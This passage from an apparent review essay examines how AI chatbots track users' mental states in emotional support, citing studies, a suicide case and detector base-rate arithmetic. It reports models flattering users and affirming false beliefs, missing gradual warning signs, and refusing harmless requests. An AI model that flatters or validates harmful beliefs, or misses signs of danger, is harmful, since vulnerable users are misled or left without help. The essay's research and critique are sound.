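Participants rated PAIR as slightly more helpful in the second week (5.14 out of 7, up from 4.94), but its estimates of how pleasant they felt did not become reliably more accurate, so better tracking probably doesn't explain the higher ratings. One participant couldn't tell whether PAIR had improved or "I interacted with it better". Nine of the 19 said that their corrections did not last or that they had given up making them, and one reported that PAIR kept treating an event from three days earlier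 as current even after the participant pointed this out.

### A comparison that comes close

To isolate the effect of tracking, researchers need to compare two chatbots that differ only in how well they follow the user. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close. Sixty adults from a university community discussed their stress with a chatbot every other day for four weeks. For half of them, the chatbot remembered only earlier conversations. The other half used a chatbot that also received sleep, heart rate and activity data from a ring they wore, and compared each day's data with that person's usual levels. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1-mini and taught the same coping skills.

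On a questionnaire about recent stress, scored from 0 to 40, the average fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that stress fell by about 2.3 points more in the ring group over 12 sessions. The plausible range ran from 4.8 points in that group's favour to 0.1 against, so the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in the ring group praised the chatbot's personalisation three times as often (44% against 14%).

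The result is encouraging but weak. Shimgekar and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. Participants answered different flyers, one of which advertised the ring, and those in the ring group started out more stressed, so they had more room to improve. Wearing a ring may also change how people think about stress, even if the chatbot doesn't use the ring's data. A bad night's sleep is only a clue to someone's mental state, and a chatbot can't learn from it what the person has come to believe or want during the conversation.

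Other long studies vary something other than tracking. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a whole well-being programme for students. Students' positive emotions improved and their loneliness fell faster than in the control group, but the programme had no effect on negative emotions. The trial is evidence that an AI programme can do lasting good, but it does not show that tracking was the reason.

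### Feeling better and being helped

In Shimgekar and colleagues' study, people whose chatbot had no ring data were in a more pleasant mood after a conversation than before it. This gain was about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale at the start of the study and grew over the four weeks, but their overall stress hardly changed. People whose chatbot had ring data gained about as much from a conversation, so comparing the two chatbots only by mood at the end of a chat would have shown no difference.

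Part of the explanation is that participants gave the first rating just after recalling and writing about something stressful, when they probably felt worse than usual. Fifteen minutes of any pleasant activity might have brought their mood back to normal without making the next day easier.

Relief can also come from something that doesn't help. In the Friday meeting example, a chatbot might agree that the user should call in sick. The user would feel better that evening, but the meeting would still happen and they would be less prepared for it. A user who rehearses the meeting instead may end the chat more nervous but do better in it. One of PAIR's users described its replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear" and later had doubts about the behaviour it had endorsed. Better tracking does not prevent this, because a model that can accurately predict what someone wants to hear can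 also flatter them more effectively, and training that rewards a simulated user's mood encourages flattery.

The benefit may also wear off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a randomised study in which some people talked to an AI that sought a relationship with them and others to one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel more positive in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but the effect shrank with repeated use and psychosocial health did not improve. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials in which AI support reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so they could easily have missed a long-term effect.

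Time spent with a chatbot can also replace time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The study was also observational, so some participants may have turned to the chatbot because their friendships were already fading.

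### The trial that is missing

A decisive trial would vary only how well a model follows its users' mental states. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) takes this approach to empathy, comparing exercise-coaching chatbots that differ in it. In its pilot, people found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying, which is a good reason to test whether such qualities help instead of assuming that they do.

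A test of tracking could give both groups the same model, which would write a private note on the user's mental state before every reply. In one group the model would revise the note after each message, while in the other the note would stay unchanged after the user's opening messages. Replies in both groups should be equally long and warm, and a separate safety check would have to read every new message so that nobody in danger got worse care. A third group could keep a journal, a comparison that Quan and colleagues also recommend, to show how much people gain just from writing about their day.

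The model with the frozen note could still reread the conversation and partly correct itself, so the researchers would have to confirm that the two versions differed. At several points in a conversation, they could ask some users what they felt and wanted, then compare the answers with the notes and replies. Gong and colleagues tested their techniques on stories but did not check whether the models followed the people they were talking to.

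The main outcome should be how people are doing several months later. A questionnaire given outside the app could cover their distress, whether the problem they brought has improved, and how much time they spend with others. Researchers should still record mood at the end of each chat to see how well it predicts these results.

Such a trial would need roughly 390 people per group, not counting dropouts, to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the usual difference between two real forms of therapy. With 30 people in each group, Shimgekar and colleagues could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Researchers running the trial should also plan in advance a separate analysis of users whose needs changed during their conversations, since warnings to therapists mainly helped the clients who were getting worse.

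If the model that revised its notes tracked people's mental states better, but its users were no better off months later than users of the other version, that would be good evidence that tracking matters less than its advocates think. If both versions tracked people equally well, finding no difference in outcomes would not count against tracking.

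## How models misread users, and what follows

Average outcomes can hide the few conversations in which misreading a user does serious harm. Models misread people in at least five ways:

| Misreading | What the user has written | What the model concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking words at face value | "I'm fine, thanks", because they have given up on the conversation | The user feels better |
| Stale reading | That the whole team got the Friday invitation | The user still expects to be fired |
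| Over-attribution | That they applied for a job | The user is excited about a new career |
| Missing a slow worsening | A bad night on Monday, a skipped meal on Thursday, cancelled plans a week later | These are three minor complaints |
| Affirming a false belief | That the neighbours send them messages through the porch light | The neighbours are sending messages |

One misreading can lead to another. A model that takes "I'm fine" literally may save a note that the user has recovered, and later rely on that old note to judge how the user feels.

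### Taking words at face value

People leave out much of what is troubling them, even with a doctor. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in UK general practices in which only four patients raised everything they wanted to discuss. Patients often left out worries about a possible diagnosis or facts about their social circumstances. Some people express distress as a physical complaint or as anger. When a US survey counted anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking along with the standard symptoms of depression, similar proportions of men and women met the criteria (30.6% of men and 33.3% of women).

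Models have trouble with distress that a user only implies. In one test that Peart and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another, models replied inappropriately to at least 20% of short messages from people with common mental health symptoms, compared with 7% for sixteen human therapists. In one of those messages, the user mentioned having just lost their job and then asked a factual question that sounds harmless unless the reader connects it with the job loss.

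Users may be franker with a chatbot than patients are with a doctor, which would give chatbots an advantage. In a screening interview with an on-screen character, people who believed the character was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who believed a person controlled it. This advantage won't help with a user who writes "I'm fine" to end the conversation.

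### Stale readings and over-attribution

In HorizonBench, models leaned towards a user's old preference after a life event had changed it. A product's memory could add to this problem. In RealCompanion, the collection of ten people's conversations with an AI companion, only 3.4% of messages depended on anything outside the current thread, but what they depended on was usually about 2,000 messages earlier.

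Behnam and colleagues found that when a message depended on context from anywhere in the conversation, the five most recent messages included a needed one 95.9% of the time. When the needed message was outside the current thread, they included it only 2.2% of the time. Relying on recent messages therefore fails almost completely for messages that need long-term memory, despite the high average. Models were also poor at judging when to look further back. A detector that read each message and the three before it identified 6 of the 40 messages that needed the distant past and wrongly flagged 40 others.

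Models also referred to earlier messages when they did not need to. When a user's message required no earlier context, models given no earlier messages never referred to the past, but models given ten, chosen without regard to relevance, used them 60.8% of the time. Calling the same messages "retrieved memories" instead of earlier turns in the chat raised their use by another 10 to 14 percentage points. Some users may have welcomed these replies, since a friend might also ask about last week's interview. But if the user has since withdrawn their application, the question shows that the model is relying on outdated information.

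RealCompanion also provides evidence of over-attribution. Three systems, running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, read each person's whole history and wrote a persona, a structured description of how that person thinks, feels and makes decisions. They recovered 86–89% of the entries in a reference persona, but only 56–59% of the entries they wrote matched it. Behnam and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of a companion that relies on a mistaken entry and congratulates a user on a job the user was unsure about.

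The extra entries could still be accurate. Models produced the reference personas, which people then reviewed, and a model had also reworded every message to protect the users' identities. The three systems agreed more closely with one another than with the reference, which may mean that they all embellish in the same way or that the reference omits things the messages support. Ten people are also too few to show how often this happens to users in general.

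More worryingly, the system produced nearly the same persona when the researchers ran it again, with an overlap of 0.93 to 0.95. A company therefore couldn't find the unsupported entries by repeating the process and discarding whatever changed. The user would be the best person to correct these entries, but can do so only if the product shows what it has saved.

### Missing a slow worsening

Professionals also miss slow changes. A British government analysis of domestic homicides found six cases in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some of these cases, the police had assessed each incident separately.

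A chatbot can fail in a similar way by not connecting a user's messages. Its safety training can also become less effective as a conversation grows longer, so it mishandles a plain statement it would have handled well at the start. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) uses simulated patients to look for this decline. They start with everyday stress and gradually press a model to overstep its role, for up to 20 turns.

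Peart and colleagues tested whether models connect what a user says in different messages. With three community mental health support workers, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the cupboard. They added five remarks suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, the user mentioned withdrawing from people, trouble concentrating, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep. The remarks came either together in the last message or one at a time, in every fifth message. Each of the three problems had a mild, a medium and a severe version, making nine scenarios.

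Two of the support workers decided how strong a reply each scenario called for, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. A model met the standard if its last reply was at least as strong as both of them expected:

| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | At least suggested support, remarks spread out |
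|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The support workers' own expectations hardly changed when the remarks were spread out. One of them expected a slightly weaker reply in one scenario.

GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in most of the 97% of conversations outside its 3%, so that low figure doesn't mean it overlooked the user's distress in all of them. But eight of the nine scenarios called for something firmer. Grok 4.3 more clearly missed the distress altogether, failing to acknowledge it in 57% of conversations when the remarks were spread out, compared with 1% when they came together.

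The scoring probably exaggerates the effect of spreading out the remarks. A language model scored only the last reply and saw only that reply and the message before it, so a chatbot that had urged the user to see a doctor five messages earlier got no credit for it. The user's messages were also scripted, so the user couldn't answer if a chatbot asked how they were coping. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model), so the products people use may do better. Still, all six models were tested under these conditions, and the Claude models' scores fell much less than the others'.

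Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' written guidelines may explain the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to share information a user would want even if they haven't asked for it, while OpenAI tells its models not to let assumptions about what users value override what they asked for. The study can't show whether this is the cause. Giving the same model each set of guidelines in turn would be a better test.

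OpenAI later reported progress on long conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) put its latest models at over 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. The results it published for such conversations were for users who asked for suicide or self-harm instructions. A model can refuse those requests every time and still not notice that someone who never asks for anything dangerous is getting worse.

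OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addresses gradual signs more directly. The company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and added "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious concerns from one conversation to the next. In its tests of long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe responses rose by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries may therefore contain errors, and an error about suicide risk could affect how the model interprets the user's later conversations.

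OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published nine days earlier, gives a less encouraging result. In long conversations with simulated users who reacted to its replies, the model complied with OpenAI's policies about as often as the one it replaced. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that such compliance scores don't show whether a reply helps or harms the user.

The newest results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports significant gains on conversations where the danger usually isn't clear from any single message. Peart and colleagues measured something close to this, but they ran their tests in June and July, before Astra's release.

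### Affirming a false belief

A supporter can accept someone's fear without accepting the belief behind it. In an example from OpenAI, a user is terrified that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear, states clearly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. To reply like this, a model has to keep what the user believes separate from what is true, as in a false-belief test. A model can pass that test and still agree with the user, because it can agree without misunderstanding what the user believes.

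Companies may unintentionally train models to agree with users. *Position* (2026) argues that when people prefer replies that affirm them, and companies train models on those preferences, the models learn to treat endorsing a belief as part of being kind. It describes reports of users who said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, while the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. According to family members, users came to treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence that their interpretation was right.

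*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth, using factual questions to which the user sometimes added a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France. The warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals on the plain questions, 11 points more when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points more when the user also expressed emotion. The gap was widest for emotional users who were wrong, which is worrying for emotional support. On these figures, though, the false belief accounts for most of the increase over the gap on plain questions, and the emotion added only about one point.

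*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth makes models less accurate. Further training can change more than a model's tone, so the paper includes control models trained on the same data without the change in tone. If the controls also become less accurate, a company could make a model both warm and truthful by choosing its training more carefully. Either way, a company that trains a model to be warmer needs to check whether the model has also become more agreeable.

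Agreement can also affect people who aren't in crisis. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), models affirmed users' actions in 51% of a set of cases in which other people had not. Two experiments with 1,604 participants found that affirming replies changed how people judged their own disputes and made them less inclined to act for the other person's benefit. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 US adults in which people who used a deliberately sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

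A user in a suicidal crisis may believe that their life is pointless, and a chatbot should avoid affirming that belief. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with public chatbots, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. One language model played users who had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide, and another labelled nine kinds of harmful reply, including validating harmful beliefs and denying the risk. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful labels per conversation, compared with 12.0 for Grok 4.3, 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5.

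A single reply could receive several labels, and the total doesn't show how many were for validating beliefs. Six experts approved the label definitions, but the model may still have applied them incorrectly. Even so, the gap between the companion apps and the two safest chatbots is probably too large for labelling mistakes to explain. Liao and colleagues tested the finished products, so the results may partly reflect companies' instructions, which can make a companion more agreeable than the model it runs on.

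If models contradicted users more often, they could also dismiss true reports as delusions. An aircraft can't steal someone's thoughts, but a person who sounds paranoid when they say a former partner is tracking their phone may be right. Treating that report as a delusion could make a victim of abuse less likely to seek help. When a model can't tell whether such a belief is true, as is often the case, it should neither confirm nor deny it.

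### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the life and death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American and former public health policy analyst. She left her job in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she told her parents that she was anxious and sleeping badly. They thought her job search explained it. By Thanksgiving she was worse, and she used the word depression for the first time. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

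Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that Rottenberg had not revealed how bad things were to her parents, best friend or therapist, who did not know she was suicidal. She had been confiding in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Months after her death, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations on Rottenberg's laptop.

ChatGPT suggested 988, the US crisis line, though nobody knows whether Reiley's daughter contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected with a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. NPR concludes that the chatbot failed to do this. OpenAI said ChatGPT is now trained to recognise indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time. Reiley believes confiding in the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other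 people. She and her husband decided not to sue, and she is campaigning for the industry to change.

Nobody can know from these facts whether Rottenberg would have lived if she had never used ChatGPT, or if it had replied differently. She might have told someone else, or nobody. The case doesn't fit neatly into any of the five kinds of misreading. ChatGPT had far more information about her state than anyone close to her, and it did suggest a crisis line. Her parents had a reasonable explanation for each sign they saw, which is how people usually fail to notice that someone is slowly getting worse.

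### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so this is about 1.35 million people a week. They are hard to identify reliably because they are a very small share of users.

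Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people who show such signs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented. Among a million users, 1,500 show the signs, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, about one in eight. In general,

share of flags that are right = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

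where *b* is the base rate (the share of people who show the signs), *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a detector that judged every message separately would be wrong even more often. In emotional support conversations the base rate should be higher. The last row of this table assumes 5%, which is also an invented figure:

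| What the detector judges | Base rate | Right flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each user, over a week | 0.15% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Each message separately | 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| Each user in an emotional support conversation | 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

This is a good reason to judge a message in context. The same words are much stronger evidence of danger from someone who has spent an hour describing their despair than from someone who has been asking about recipes.

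A second check would also help. If another detector with the same rates examined the 11,335 flagged users, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would correctly flag 1,215 people and wrongly flag about 100. But it would also miss another 135 people who were in danger, bringing the total missed to 285 of the original 1,500. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because a dark joke that fools one detector may well fool another.

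The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. The 0.15% figure also counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at their plans or do not mention them.

Low base rates also affect how to judge human mistakes. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, though many had known risk factors. If staff place nearly all their patients in the low-risk group, most deaths can come from that group even when each patient's risk really was low, so the 88% figure alone doesn't show that staff judged poorly.

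### What each kind of error costs

If a model fails to notice that a user is planning suicide, the user may die. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the product does next. An unnecessary question does little harm, but if the model refuses to keep talking, someone who was sad but safe may learn to hide such feelings. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would let adults name a trusted contact who can receive a notification when the user may need support. A mistaken notification could reveal something private and frighten a friend or relative.

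Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose the company makes its detector more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of the people in danger but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among a million users, it now catches 1,485 people instead of 1,350 and wrongly flags 49,925 instead of 9,985. That is about 296 more false alarms for each additional person caught, which may be acceptable if a flag only makes the model reread the conversation before it replies, but would be far too many if each flag sent the police to someone's home.

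Companies therefore need to measure both kinds of error. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to count both harmful replies and unnecessary refusals as failures. Its own results from June 2026 show why both matter. Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests, but some of its replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. The company says it largely dealt with this by changing the instructions in its app. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, handling dangerous requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones.

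Experts do not always agree on which replies are mistakes. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists who rated 360 replies agreed poorly because some put safety first while others gave more weight to keeping the person talking or to that person's culture. A model that always followed one psychiatrist's judgment would therefore often be wrong according to another.

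The other misreadings usually do less harm at first, but the harm can add up. A user may forgive a chatbot for consoling them about a worry they no longer have, but several of PAIR's users stopped correcting the chatbot when their corrections didn't last. That left it with less evidence of its mistakes. A trait that a chatbot wrongly attributes to a user can persist for longer, because it may shape replies for months without being mentioned in any of them. A user may also come to believe they are fragile if a chatbot keeps treating them that way.

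Affirming a false belief can harm users even when they are not delusional. Someone who is wrongly convinced that their sister will never forgive them may feel understood when a chatbot agrees, and never write to her. Neither the user nor the company is likely to record this as an error, because the user liked the reply.

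## When a model should infer, ask or hold back

A supporter who is unsure what a user wants can act on the best guess, ask, or write a reply that suits several possible states. The right choice depends on how confident the supporter is and how harmful each mistake would be.

In the Friday example, the user had probably wanted to be heard, then wrote, "So what do I even say to him on Friday?" The Bayesian filter gave a 75% chance that they now wanted a plan. Suppose we assign each possible reply a penalty, using invented numbers. Giving a plan to someone who wants to be heard gets a penalty of 10, because it can feel like a brush-off, and consoling someone who wants a plan gets 6. Asking a question gets 2, because the user has to do some work before getting any help. A mixed reply, which briefly acknowledges the fear and offers one possible opening line for Friday, gets 3 because it gives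 neither kind of user quite enough.

| Reply | Cost if the user wants to be heard | Cost if the user wants a plan | Average cost at a 75% chance of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Help with a plan | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Ask which they want | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Mixed reply | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Ask a second question | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Asking is slightly better than acting on the best guess, even though that guess would be right 75% of the time. With these penalties, asking first is best whenever the chance that the user wants a plan is between 33% and 80%.

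A second question carries a larger penalty than the first because the user has already answered one and is still waiting for help. With a penalty of 4, asking again is never the best choice, whatever the supporter's estimate. After one question, the supporter should console the user if the chance that they want help with a plan is below 50%, help with a plan if it is above 70%, and send the mixed reply in between.

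The table also assumes that the user's answer is accurate. If one answer in ten is misleading and the supporter acts on it, the average loss from asking is 2.7, and helping with a plan becomes slightly better than asking. Distressed people may not know what they want, or may say "whatever you think" because choosing is one more task. An offer they can ignore is easier for them than an open question such as "What are you looking for from this conversation?"

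When one of the possible states is dangerous, even a small chance of it can justify a question. If failing to notice a suicidal user counts as a harm of 1,000 on the same scale, a question with a harm of 2 is worth asking as soon as the chance that the user is suicidal exceeds 0.2%. A mixed reply is a poor choice here because the supporter needs to know whether the user is suicidal. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide, despite some people's worry that asking could plant the idea.

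### What experiments suggest about asking

There is little evidence on how questions affect ordinary support conversations. The studies of PAIR and of the 114 conversations between strangers suggest that questions make a supporter seem more attentive. But neither study randomly varied how many questions people received, so they can't show at what point questions become tiresome.

Xu and colleagues built UKA, a system that keeps several guesses about what a user needs. Choosing replies that test those guesses helped it little, but its rules for reconsidering them may be more useful to a designer. UKA looks for another explanation of the user's needs when it holds fewer guesses than its limit, when a new guess fits the latest message better than all the old ones, or when its confidence remains spread too evenly across its guesses. A support product could use the last condition as a signal to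 ask the user. Xu and colleagues also warn that a generic supportive reply can look helpful but miss what the user needs and provoke pushback, which is the main risk of relying on mixed replies.

A supporter can also state a guess tentatively: "It sounds as if the meeting itself worries you more than losing the job. Is that right?" This gives the user something specific to correct. Much probably depends on how the supporter responds to disagreement, as with the empathic reflections that Elliott and colleagues studied, because a tentative tone does little good if the user writes "not really" and the supporter carries on as if the guess were right.

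Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* for judging models on this kind of revision. In their account of "mutual theory of mind", each side interprets the other and improves that interpretation through feedback over several turns. They suggest counting how many turns a model needs to reach a correct reading. For emotional support, evaluators would also need to measure how the user felt during the conversation, because a model could reach the right answer quickly by interrogating the user.

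Even when a user describes their state clearly, the model still has to infer what follows from it. When Yadav and colleagues gave weaker models Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning about how a conversation would continue, the models' scores rose by up to 76 percentage points. This suggests that models can use a good explanation of how a mental state leads to behaviour, although some of the reasoning may just have indicated the right option.

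### The case against accurate tracking

A model could harm users even if it reads them correctly. In a position paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI intrusive if it predicts their thoughts too accurately, and eerie or manipulative if it mirrors their emotions too well. The paper includes no experiment on these reactions. If they are right, the discomfort at least gives users a warning. A product that read people equally well but concealed it would cause less discomfort, so it would be harder to resist.

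If a user tells a companion app that evenings are the worst part of the day, the company could use this to check in at nine o'clock or to offer a paid upgrade then. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 83% at predicting the continuations in Yadav and colleagues' test, which include attempts at persuasion as well as support. Supporting people and persuading them probably draw on much of the same ability, so a developer can't easily improve one without improving the other.

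A model can manipulate people without tracking their mental states. Flattery works on many users, and someone can come to depend on a companion that is equally warm to everyone. A model that does track a user's mental state can also tell when that person is easiest to influence. But tracking could also help it notice dependence, for instance when a user who used to mention friends every week stops mentioning them.

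The privacy objection applies even if no one misuses the model's influence. The user who missed her sister's wedding chose to say that she had written a letter. If the product then saves "fears rejection by her family" or "possible depression", it has recorded something she didn't choose to share. The note may be wrong, and if it is right, it may be more sensitive than anything she wrote. It could also reach people she never meant to tell, through a data breach, a court order or a partner who picks up her phone.

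### Limiting the use of inferred states

One reply to these objections is to restrict what a company may use its inferences for. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, OpenAI commits to optimising replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. In the *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI also promised not to let the models be used to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy.

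A purpose limit addresses manipulation most directly, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps to it, and the company can break it unintentionally. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI linked the problem to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. A promise is therefore more credible when the company tests for the harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

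Letting users see and correct what a product has inferred works better against mistakes than against manipulation, because an accurate note is just as useful to a manipulative product after the user has seen it. A user could open a page, find the note "still dreading Friday's meeting" and delete it if it was wrong. Corrections did not always last in PAIR, and to make this one last, the company would also have to remove any later conclusions that depended on the note.

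Letting users see a model's saved notes about them also has drawbacks. Someone who feels hopeless may be hurt to read that a chatbot has labelled them with "low self-worth", and an abusive partner could read the same page. OpenAI's 2025 Spec explained that some models write private reasoning before they answer, which users can see at most in summary. The saved notes may therefore omit the inference that shaped a particular reply, if it existed only in that reasoning.

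When an inference affects the next reply, the model may do better to check it with the user, for example by saying, "On Monday you were dreading the meeting. Is that still how you feel?" The user can then correct the assumption before the model relies on it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the newest version of the spec as telling models to work in what they know about a user silently or naturally where possible. That makes conversation smoother, but if a model uses its memory silently, the user may not notice a wrong assumption and so can't correct it.

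Not storing a model's inferences about a user's mental state is the best protection against their later exposure. The protection is weaker if the company keeps the conversation, because a model could reread it and infer the same things in seconds. It also doesn't prevent manipulation during the conversation. Most messages don't depend on earlier conversations, so users would often lose little if the model forgot its inferences. Users who are getting worse over several weeks could lose more, because their decline may be visible only across conversations.

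A company could delete notes about moods after a few days, keep the facts a user has asked it to remember, and restrict access to any record of serious danger. OpenAI already separates some of this information from ordinary memory by using safety summaries. Deleting notes about moods would also make the model less likely to assume that a user still feels the fear they described last month.

### What developers ask of their models

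OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Spec covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

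In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, or help someone reconsider an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

The Spec's rules on memory are directly relevant to tracking a user's mental state. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), models should carry forward users' preferences and corrections so that people don't have to repeat themselves. They should also keep what a user said separate from what the model inferred, and make no unsupported claims about what the product has stored, deleted or forgotten.

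In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. OpenAI recommends that the model ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Simply placing the order would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would take it too far. A supporter could ask a similar question when someone who wanted help last week not texting a former partner now wants help writing the text.

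Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The cake example is fairly easy because the user stated both wishes. A harder case for emotional support would be a user who asks for help contacting a former partner and has never mentioned wanting to avoid them, but whose messages suggest that contact always leaves the user worse off. The model would then have only its inference to weigh against a clear request.

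In the previous year's Spec, OpenAI told models what to do when it was unclear whether a user was following up or changing the subject. They were to assume that the earlier context still applied if this was plausible, taking into account how much time had passed. The rule was about which instructions to follow, and it is sensible for that purpose, but applying it to a user's mood would be risky because it would encourage outdated readings of how the user feels.

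Anthropic takes a similar approach to unstated needs in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude should consider a person's immediate request, the goal behind it and the standards they would expect a good answer to meet, and interpret the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

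Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide this support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources. Under the constitution's guidance on manipulation, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. A model could apply this to replies based on a user's inferred mental state by checking whether the user would object to learning why it chose them.

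OpenAI takes a similar position on dependence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) records an earlier change to the Spec, under which models should support users' real-world relationships and discourage dependence, especially in conversations involving loneliness, emotional intimacy or personal advice. Under the October 2026 version, models should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. A model that tried to encourage such contact by recommending friends or a therapist at the end of every reply would be giving that kind of lecture.

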